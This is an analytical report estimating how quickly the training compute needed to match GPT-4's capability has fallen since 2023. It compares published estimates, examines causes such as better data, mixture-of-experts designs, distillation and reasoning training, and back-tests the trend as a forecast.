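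The critic also suspected that later models were more heavily tuned to benchmarks and had been trained on more of the test questions. Removing models one at a time cannot reveal this, because most recent models would be affected. Despite these objections, the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher did not take 60× at face value and estimated 20× a year overall, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 200×.

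### Separating compute from better methods

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone* does not depend on finding several models at the same level. It uses the paper's formula for capability, k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k the return to compute and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the paper compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. It had three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. On average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Subtracting k·ln(F) from a model's capability leaves b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly fall is therefore

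exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 5.9

or about 6×. The result differs widely between the families:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

A rough calculation makes clear why k matters so much. The capability of leading models has risen by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading models has grown about 5× a year. The extra compute accounts for k·ln(5) of the yearly rise in capability, which leaves 0.55 − k·ln(5) for better methods. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential gives

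yearly fall ≈ e^(0.55/k) / 5

With k at 0.20, 0.168 and 0.12, the formula gives yearly falls of 3×, 5× and 20×, close to the published results. If k is smaller, better methods account for more of the progress, and making the same progress without them would have taken more compute. Lowering k by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, therefore raises the yearly fall more than sixfold.

*A Rosetta Stone* found no explanation for the low value from Llama 3.1 and treats it with more suspicion than the others, but found no strong reason to leave it out. Scher objected that the central estimate rests on only twelve models, fewer than the direct method used, so it is not obviously more reliable. Scher also thought it wrong to exclude distilled models, because developers who are catching up will learn from whatever models they can get. Including distilled models made little difference. It allowed the paper to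 add Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the result was about 5×.

Estimating k from all models with known compute, whatever their methods, uses far more data and gives a k of 0.22. This lowers the yearly fall to 2.7× for the most capable models and 3.5× for those with the best methods for their time. But later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this estimate counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. Its k is probably too high and its yearly fall too low.

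A fourth version uses ordinary least squares to estimate the effects of compute and release date simultaneously, and gives 20× a year (95% interval 7–40×). This can in principle separate the two effects, but compute and release date have risen together so closely that their effects are hard to distinguish in the data. The pooled and least-squares versions come from the same paper but give about 3× and 20×, which is good evidence that k cannot be estimated precisely from the available models.

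All these versions assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. They describe progress among models in general, so they apply to GPT-4's level only if the saving at that level is typical.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made essentially the same calculation with a different measure of capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. If Y is the time horizon, F the training compute and γ the percentage by which Y rises for each 1% more compute, then

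growth from better methods = (growth of Y) / γ − (growth of F)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The result was 1.265, and e^1.265 is about 3.5× a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×.

This estimate has the advantage of including post-training, which improves a model's ability to carry out long tasks. Its weakness is again the return to compute, γ, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They also inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The lines for the two families were roughly straight and had similar slopes, but they flattened somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues therefore urge caution about applying the estimate more widely.

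### The figure of 3× and its possible bias

The 3× figure that many discussions use comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text after pre-training. The paper's formula is

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

where L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The two q terms express how efficiently the methods of a given year use parameters and data. A doubling of q_D, for instance, has the same effect on loss as twice as much text. The paper assumes that both grow exponentially, and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about 3× a year.

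Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the formula treats all developers in the same year as having equally good methods. In reality, methods differ, and developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well theirs work. A developer with excellent methods might stop at a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat its rivals. In that case, the models trained on the most data would tend to be built with worse methods, which would make additional data look less useful than it is. The estimate of β would then be too low, and the estimated rate of progress, which is calculated by dividing by β, would be too high.

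Some evidence suggests that β was too low. It was about 0.37 in experiments that kept methods fixed but about 0.04 in the data on real models, roughly a ninth as much. Whitfill first guessed that the estimate overstated progress by a factor of nine. This factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, the requirement would fall by 3^(1/9), or 1.13×, per year instead of 3×.

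Progress of 1.13× a year is hard to reconcile with the models that have matched GPT-4. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen by less than a third in two years, but DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Whitfill also presents the factor of nine only as a rough indication. The experiments differ from the observational data in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap in β to the size of the models in their data. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because the estimate of progress is too low if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when better methods went with less data and 16.5% when they went with more.

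The objection applies most clearly to estimates that compare developers with different methods, such as the pooled version in *A Rosetta Stone*. Estimating k within a single model family, whose members share methods, largely avoids it. The direct method does not require an estimate of the return to compute.

For GPT-4's level, the bigger limitation of the 3× figure is that its data end in 2023, when hardly anyone had begun to match GPT-4. The data also leave out post-training. Epoch AI later recalculated the figure with updated data and got the same central estimate, but with a wider 95% interval of 1.5–64×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study for its range of roughly 2–6× a year, so the range cannot reflect the small models of 2025.

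### Checks against GPT-3 and falling prices

Another check compares the scores of models trained with about the same compute, in this case GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which came five years later. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older models would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result is a saving of 2–5× a year, or between 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years, so a single pair of models leaves the rate quite uncertain. The comparison also starts almost three years before GPT-4, so it is more useful as a long-run average than as a measure of the fall since GPT-4.

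The prices of running models are evidence that does not depend on estimates of training compute. A model with fewer active parameters usually takes less compute to train and to run, so training compute and running compute should fall together to some extent. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among the models with the best combinations of price and score.

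The cost of a given score fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on competition mathematics, partly because of competition between companies and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which have lower profit margins because any company can host them. For these models, the cost fell 4.6× and 4.7× a year. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, and adjusting for this leaves a fall of about 3× a year from better methods. This result depends on using only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2× a year before the hardware adjustment, and the 90% interval included no fall.

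The price fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31× a year in the highest group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7× in the lowest. GPT-4 scored 35.7% on the full GPQA, which suggests that it belongs below the 40–60% group, so the price of matching it probably fell relatively slowly over this period. Scher found that the price per token fell 20× a year from March 2023 for index scores of 20 and above. That calculation starts a year earlier and ignores the fact that newer models write more tokens.

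A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took an eleventh of the training compute of its older Qwen2.5-72B, but Scher estimated that running the Artificial Analysis index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Their prices per token were similar, but the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens and the older one 8.5 million. The newer model still needed only about a third as much arithmetic to write its answers, because it has far fewer active parameters. Prices are therefore only a loose guide to compute, and we cannot tell from the 3× figure whether training compute fell 5× or 10× a year.

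Although the lower estimates are similar, they don't confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists Epoch AI's figure, the price-based figure and a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three correspond to halving the required compute every six to eight months. Epoch AI's figure describes pre-training up to 2023, and the price-based figure describes the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025. The three could agree even if the training compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen much faster.

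### The rate at GPT-4's level

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and put the yearly fall at about 10×, with an 80% chance that it was between 2× and 50×. This was a personal judgement covering all training compute, including post-training, and Ho warned against trusting any exact number. But Ho thought a fall of several times a year was likely, because several different methods and individual comparisons supported it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether automated AI research could accelerate itself. Existing estimates of the fall differed by an order of magnitude, and this disagreement added more uncertainty to the result than all the model's other inputs combined.

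The evidence on GPT-4 itself is more consistent than the full range of estimates. Between March 2023 and mid-2025, the training compute needed to match it on a broad index fell about 5× a year excluding very small models, or about 9× including them. If the base model must also match GPT-4's knowledge, the compute needed fell about 3× a year up to DeepSeek-V3. The estimates of 16× and 60× mostly describe catching up with stronger models in less than a year, so there is little reason to apply them to GPT-4.

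| Estimate | Yearly fall | What it measures | Does it apply to GPT-4's level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8× | Two models, with knowledge included | Yes |
| GPT-4 to Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.9× | Two models, with long reasoning allowed | Yes |
| Line through the record, Epoch index | about 5× | Four or five models at GPT-4's score | Yes |
| MIRI, scores of 20 and above | 8.6× | Eight models, some very small | Yes |
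| MIRI, all levels | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | Catch-up at many levels | No |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | 10× or 300× | The two ranges around GPT-4's score | Yes, but too unstable to use |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model families | 6× (4–20×) | Methods of the most capable models | Only if savings are equal at all levels |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, pooled | 2.7–3.5× | The same, with k from all models | As above, and probably too low |
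| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, least squares | 20× (7–40×) | Compute and date estimated together | Only if savings are equal at all levels |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5–64×) | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | No, the data end too early |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (1.9–37×) | Length of tasks completed | Only indirectly |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | 2–5× | Better MMLU scores at equal compute | Only as a long-run average |
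| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3× | Cost of running open-weight models | Only as a cross-check |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | All training compute, models in general | Only as a general guide |

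## Finding out what made the savings possible

Between March 2023 and April 2025, the training compute needed to match GPT-4 fell about 30-fold. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate the causes, because it would mean training many models to GPT-4's level and changing one method at a time. Researchers have run such experiments on much smaller models. Some of the models that matched GPT-4 also give evidence about the causes, because they used certain new methods and not others.

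### Better algorithms, mostly older than GPT-4

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the obvious explanation, that researchers kept inventing better algorithms. It covered 2012 to 2023, a period over which Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The paper measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f.

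Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4 and the models that matched it. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and the method for keeping track of word order. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, gives 21.7×. But a single model that combined the changes was only 7.9× more efficient than the LSTM. The gains overlap, so multiplying savings from separate papers can greatly overstate the total.

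Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better training text (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) raises the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was scale-dependent, meaning that it grew with the amount of compute used. It was about 8× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves gives 77× for the largest runs of 2017 and 352× for a typical large run of 2023, which they estimate used 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

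The second scale-dependent change was in how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling laws. Following the older advice wasted a small share of the compute in small runs and a larger share in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction gave a 3.7× saving in compute in 2023, assuming that developers had actually followed the older advice.

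All the other changes together came to 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one because the gains multiply:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

This is a share of the gains that the study reconstructed, which are 6.5 times smaller than those Ho and colleagues had estimated and depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's reported active parameters. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over about five further powers of ten. Over that range, a small error in either slope becomes a large one. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow their gap with Transformers. The finding that the Transformer's advantage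 grows with scale is fairly convincing, but the 352× figure is much less so.

### Why this leaves the fall since GPT-4 unexplained

Both of the large changes came before GPT-4. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 is a Transformer. If the unofficial accounts of its size are right, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on about 46 tokens per active parameter, more than twice the optimum of about 20 under the Chinchilla scaling laws. Developers who matched GPT-4 later could not have saved much compute by adopting either change.

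They also couldn't benefit from these changes becoming more valuable at larger scales. The Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because developers kept training larger models. But GPT-4's level is fixed, so a new method saves a fixed proportion of the compute needed to reach it, however many chips other developers buy. The compute requirement will keep falling only if developers keep finding or adopting further improvements.

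Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how an old reference point can mislead. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without improving the design, the models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The study stops in 2023, so large algorithmic gains since then remain possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess that from 2018 to early 2026, better learning algorithms other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction raised training efficiency by less than 10×, or about 30% a year. At that rate, they would account for a factor of about 1.7 in the 30-fold saving between GPT-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The author has no experience of training language models and calls the essay a quick attempt, but the guess includes a generous allowance for methods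 that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

### Mixture-of-experts designs

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters among many small sub-networks, called experts, and a separate component picks a few of them for each token. The technique doesn't require a stronger model to learn from, and DeepSeek and others have published detailed designs.

Estimates of the saving over an ordinary model vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use 2× at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. In one, it is 7× for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and in the other it is 20× for a run of 10^20 FLOP. The saving may well grow with scale, but these two estimates are hard to reconcile because the smaller run has the larger saving.

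GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model itself, so none of these figures applies to it directly. It used about 16% of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 11% and DeepSeek-V3 less than 6%. Later developers could therefore save compute with mixture-of-experts only by improving on GPT-4's early version of the design. Phi-4 and Qwen2-72B made large savings without it. They use all their parameters for every token, and they reached GPT-4's level with about 4% and 14% of its compute, respectively.

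### Better-filtered text

Training a model on a token of spam takes as much compute as training it on a token from a good textbook, so filtering out spam leaves more compute for useful text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. According to Millidge, matching Qwen3 with text like Llama 2's would take many times more compute.

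Millidge argued from experience and proposed settling the matter by training old and new designs on both old and new text. A year later, Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for) to UltraFineWeb (text that a trained classifier selected from a far larger web crawl). They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

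At the largest size, better text gave a 12× saving over the six years (1.51× a year), and better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). Changing both together gave about 15× (1.57× a year), much less than the 44× you would get by multiplying the two. The gains overlap, as they did for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

These results support Millidge on the ranking of the two causes but give a much slower rate than the 5× a year observed at GPT-4's level. This may be partly because the largest runs used only about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and some recipe changes help only in large runs. Small runs probably overstate the benefit of filtering, however. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can absorb more of it, and a strict filter may leave so little text that a large model must be trained on it repeatedly. Forethought cites a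 study which found that, with enough compute, the best choice is not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues note that, in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

Which training data is better also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiments, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older pages from Reddit. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents help little with those. Alibaba filled Qwen3's training text with mathematics, code and exam-style questions, and Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Selecting data this way can help a small model reach GPT-4's scores without acquiring all of GPT-4's knowledge.

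A small classifier can filter text, so filtering does not require a model at GPT-4's level. But developers can improve a selection from a fixed supply of text only so far, and most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl.

### Synthetic data and distillation

When good text runs short, a developer can have a model write more. In strict distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. This gives it more information than ordinary text, which contains only the token that came next. Commercial services rarely reveal full probabilities, so most developers who learn from somebody else's model train on its written answers. That makes distillation hard to separate from synthetic data in general.

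DistilBERT is the usual example of how much compute distillation can save. It needed only 3% of its teacher's training compute, a 33-fold saving. Its 40% fewer parameters account for a factor of only 1.7, and the remaining factor of about 20 came from much less training. But DistilBERT is a small model for analysing text, built when models could hardly hold a conversation, so it is a poor guide to the savings in models that matched GPT-4.

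Microsoft's Phi models are a more relevant case. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes the first, phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for programming. Microsoft trained it on roughly eight passes through about 7 billion tokens of text. Some of the text came from filtered web pages, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest in the style of a textbook. By the usual rule, the training run took only about 4×10^20 FLOP. The paper acknowledges that a model trained on another model's output can outperform that model more easily on a narrow task like this one.

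Phi-4 applied the same approach much more broadly. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) credits the model's performance to better data, a better order of training and new post-training methods. The architecture changed very little from Phi-3. Every stage of training used synthetic text, some of it produced by several models working together or by a model revising its own drafts. Such text can be better than the teacher model's first answer, which helps explain how a student model can outperform its teacher.

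Abdin and colleagues report that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, while Phi-4 clearly beat GPT-4, its teacher, on science and mathematics questions. Phi-4 therefore needed a teacher roughly as capable as the original GPT-4, though that teacher may have been a later version.

The size of the saving is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4's training run used 9.3×10^23 FLOP, 23 times less than GPT-4's. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models, reports that the run took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, or about 970,000 chip hours. At 28–43% utilisation, that is 1.0 to 1.5×10^24 FLOP, so the saving could be as small as 14×. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher model or generate the synthetic text.

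Alibaba relied on teacher models even more openly for its smaller Qwen3 models, using what the *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls "strong-to-weak distillation". The results for the smallest models were mixed. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 36.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, against 23.7 for an older Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. But the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 6.5, below an older model with 1.5 billion, so distillation did not always make up for smaller size.

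*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that models improved when they learned from weaker teacher models during pre-training, and that larger teachers did not always give better results. In runs with 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion. The models were small and the finding covers only pre-training, but it suggests that a developer cut off from stronger models could still save some compute by training a modest teacher of its own.

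### How much of the fall came from data and distillation

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is mainly about how distillation lowers running costs, although it is often cited for the view that distillation explains the recent fall in required training compute. It argues that leading models keep improving and developers distil them into small ones, so a given quality becomes available in ever smaller and cheaper models. On training compute, it concludes only that better data must help by some unknown amount.

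The essay does estimate a breakdown for one model, nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's scores for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), software that makes fuller use of the chips (2.5×), and better data (8×). Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the resulting rate is close to the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured.

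Distillation keeps lowering the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability for as long as teacher models improve. If a new teacher is better than last year's, a student of the same size will usually be better too, and a smaller student can then do what the old one did. This answers one objection to the argument about running costs, which is that distillation should bring a single large saving when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones.

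Epoch AI raises a more serious objection, which is that some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress. If distillation were the main cause, leaving those models out should have lowered the measured rate of progress, but in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* it made little difference. However, such exclusions are bound to be incomplete, because developers seldom disclose everything in their training text and recent web pages contain a great deal of model-written material.

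Phi-4 gives a rough idea of the size, because it is not a mixture-of-experts model, does not reason at length and differs little in architecture from its predecessor. At 1.57× a year, filtered text and published recipes would have cut the compute needed by about 2.2× between GPT-4's release and Phi-4's, which leaves between 6× and 10× of Phi-4's total saving unexplained. Synthetic data, distillation and post-training are the most likely sources of this remainder. Because it is calculated by subtraction, the remainder also includes any tuning to benchmarks and any effect that Patel and Han's small experiments missed. Even so, Phi-4's training text probably accounts for the largest share of its saving.

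### The dispute over Chinese developers and American models

Several of the models that matched GPT-4 with the least training compute are Chinese, and American officials believe their developers saved compute by learning from American models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made this accusation against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint security advisory. The agencies described this practice, known as distillation, as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the value of the data DeepSeek had obtained this way.

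The advisory does not measure how much of any model's performance came from distillation. It lists a dozen American models as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, but most of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released the original V3, the model that matters most here, in December 2024. Those models can only have contributed to later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available in time, so the original V3 could have been distilled from them.

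Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become normal industrial practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, university researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a developer pays once for a difficult answer and can then use it in training repeatedly.

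A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two other sources, both familiar with Chinese developers, called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Figures that Anthropic published in early 2026 allow a rough check. It accused three companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples, but it is about 1% or less of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's pre-training text. DeepSeek, the third company, had only 150,000 exchanges,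 which Lambert considers negligible.

Lambert does not think distillation was crucial, though he calls it a shortcut to more compute and expects it to help most in fields where a developer has no training material of its own. Token counts are also a crude measure, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can matter more than billions of ordinary ones. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a growing part of a model's performance comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

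Millidge agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). American developers pay human experts to write out solutions, while Chinese developers take similar material from American models because it costs less. If they lost access, they could hire experts too. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, worst for companies without a large technology business behind them.

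The American position is probably right that distillation shortened the work, but wrong if it means that Chinese developers could not have done the work without distillation. DeepSeek-V3's base model matched GPT-4 on MMLU before post-training, the stage in which developers mostly use a teacher's answers. A developer who wants only GPT-4's level today hardly needs access to American services, because DeepSeek-V3 and several other open-weight models are already at least that good, and anybody can download one and use it as a teacher.

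### Reasoning training

In reasoning training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to work at length, test its results and try another approach when one fails. Gundlach and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI that the move from conventional to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The benefit is mostly on tasks whose answers can be checked.

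Some of the compute saved in training is used up later, when people use the model. Suppose reasoning training lets a model the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B match one trained with ten times as much compute, which avoids about 6×10^24 FLOP of training. Each extra token the model writes takes 6.6 billion FLOP, so if its answers are 5,000 tokens longer, the extra compute cancels out the saving after about 190 billion answers. A small developer with a few thousand users would never reach that number, but a company with a billion users, each asking one question a day, would reach it in just over six months.

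Reasoning training does not require a stronger model. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a plain base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from a stronger model. According to Millidge, this was less efficient and the result was a little odd, but it worked.

Small models have more difficulty because the method needs some successes to reinforce. A model that solves one problem in ten gives the algorithm something to learn from after about ten attempts, while one that solves one in ten thousand uses most of its compute on failures. Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks the gains probably grow with scale. A developer can get around this by first training the small model on a larger model's reasoning, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The smallest models could therefore learn to reason with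 little compute because a developer had already trained a large model to reason.

The first large savings did not require reasoning training. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3's base model reached GPT-4's level without writing long answers, and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B came close. Reasoning training does more to explain why the newest small models far exceed GPT-4 in competition mathematics but barely match it in knowledge.

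### Small models trained on more text

The models that matched GPT-4 are mostly much smaller than it was, but their size alone doesn't explain the saving in training compute. A smaller model needs less compute per token, in both training and use, but it also learns less from each token, so it must be trained on more text to reach the same loss.

In the standard formula, one part of the loss shrinks as the number of parameters grows and another shrinks as the amount of text grows. Suppose both have an exponent of 0.3 and are equally large when the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and text. Halving the model then requires 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. Running the model takes half as much compute, but training it takes 20% more. A model a quarter of the size needs about 11 times as much text and 2.8 times as much training compute.

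Developers accept this because they expect to run the model a great deal. Patel and Han say that leading developers train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla laws recommend, partly to save compute in reinforcement learning, where the model also has to write enormous numbers of tokens. The extra text therefore makes the fall in required training compute look smaller than it is.

### Which savings would continue if the frontier stood still

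Only some of these causes depend on the leading developers continuing to advance. The estimated savings below come from different methods and overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total.

| Cause | Approximate saving | Does it need a stronger model? | If the frontier stood still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and Chinchilla scaling | about 1,300× over LSTMs by 2023 | No | Already used up at GPT-4's level |
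| Other changes to design and training | 1.2–1.3× a year | No | Would continue slowly |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2–20× over ordinary models, less over GPT-4 | No | Would continue, with less left to gain |
| Better-filtered text | about 1.5× a year in small runs | No | Would continue until good text ran short |
| Synthetic data and distillation | perhaps 6–10× for Phi-4, with post-training | Usually one near the target's level | Would continue at first, then weaken |
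| Reasoning training | about 10× on suitable tasks | No, but small models benefit from one | Would continue |
| Small models with more text | None, it costs extra compute | No | Would still lower running costs only |

Distillation would help less in a pause because the teachers would stop improving. Many of the models that matched GPT-4 with the least compute learned from models that had already surpassed it, such as the large Qwen3 model that taught Qwen3-30B-A3B. If every leading developer had stopped at GPT-4 in March 2023, no such teacher would have existed. Phi-4 is the best evidence that a teacher at about GPT-4's level can be enough, at least for science and mathematics. But once followers had learned what they could from the existing teachers, any further compute savings would have to come from other methods.

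New scale-dependent improvements would also become rarer if nobody trained larger models. A method that saves little in a small run is easy to overlook, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. Followers would have fewer new ideas to copy too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, which have abundant compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. If these companies stopped publishing research or releasing models that show what is possible, followers would lose this source of ideas, even if they could still learn from all the old models.

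Filtering, refinements to mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning depend much less on the leaders. Developers with little compute already work on all three, and DeepSeek's published designs show that they can make substantial improvements themselves. These savings would probably continue for some years, though the controlled experiments suggest that filtering and better designs alone save well under 2× a year.

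## Testing the trend as a forecast

A line fitted to past models will match them fairly well even if it cannot predict later ones. A better check is a back-test, which fits the line using only models released by a cutoff date and compares its predictions with the models that came later.

Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2024 and matching GPT-4 means reaching its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The record then consists of GPT-4, Qwen2-72B (a near-tie) and Phi-4, and the line through them falls 5.7× a year. The fixed rates of 3×, 10× and 60× can start from Phi-4, which held the record at the time:

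compute needed = (9.3 × 10^23) / r^t

where r is the yearly fall and t is the number of years since Phi-4's release on 12 December 2024.

| Date | Lowest compute known, FLOP | Fitted line (5.7×) | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | 7.1×10^23 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 5.4×10^23 | 6.1×10^23 | 3.9×10^23 | 2.0×10^23 |
| 5 August 2025 | 5.5×10^23 (gpt-oss-20b, a probable match) | 3.4×10^23 | 4.6×10^23 | 2.1×10^23 | 6.6×10^22 |
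| 12 December 2026 | No lower figure for a likely match | 3.2×10^22 | 1.0×10^23 | 9.3×10^21 | 2.6×10^20 |

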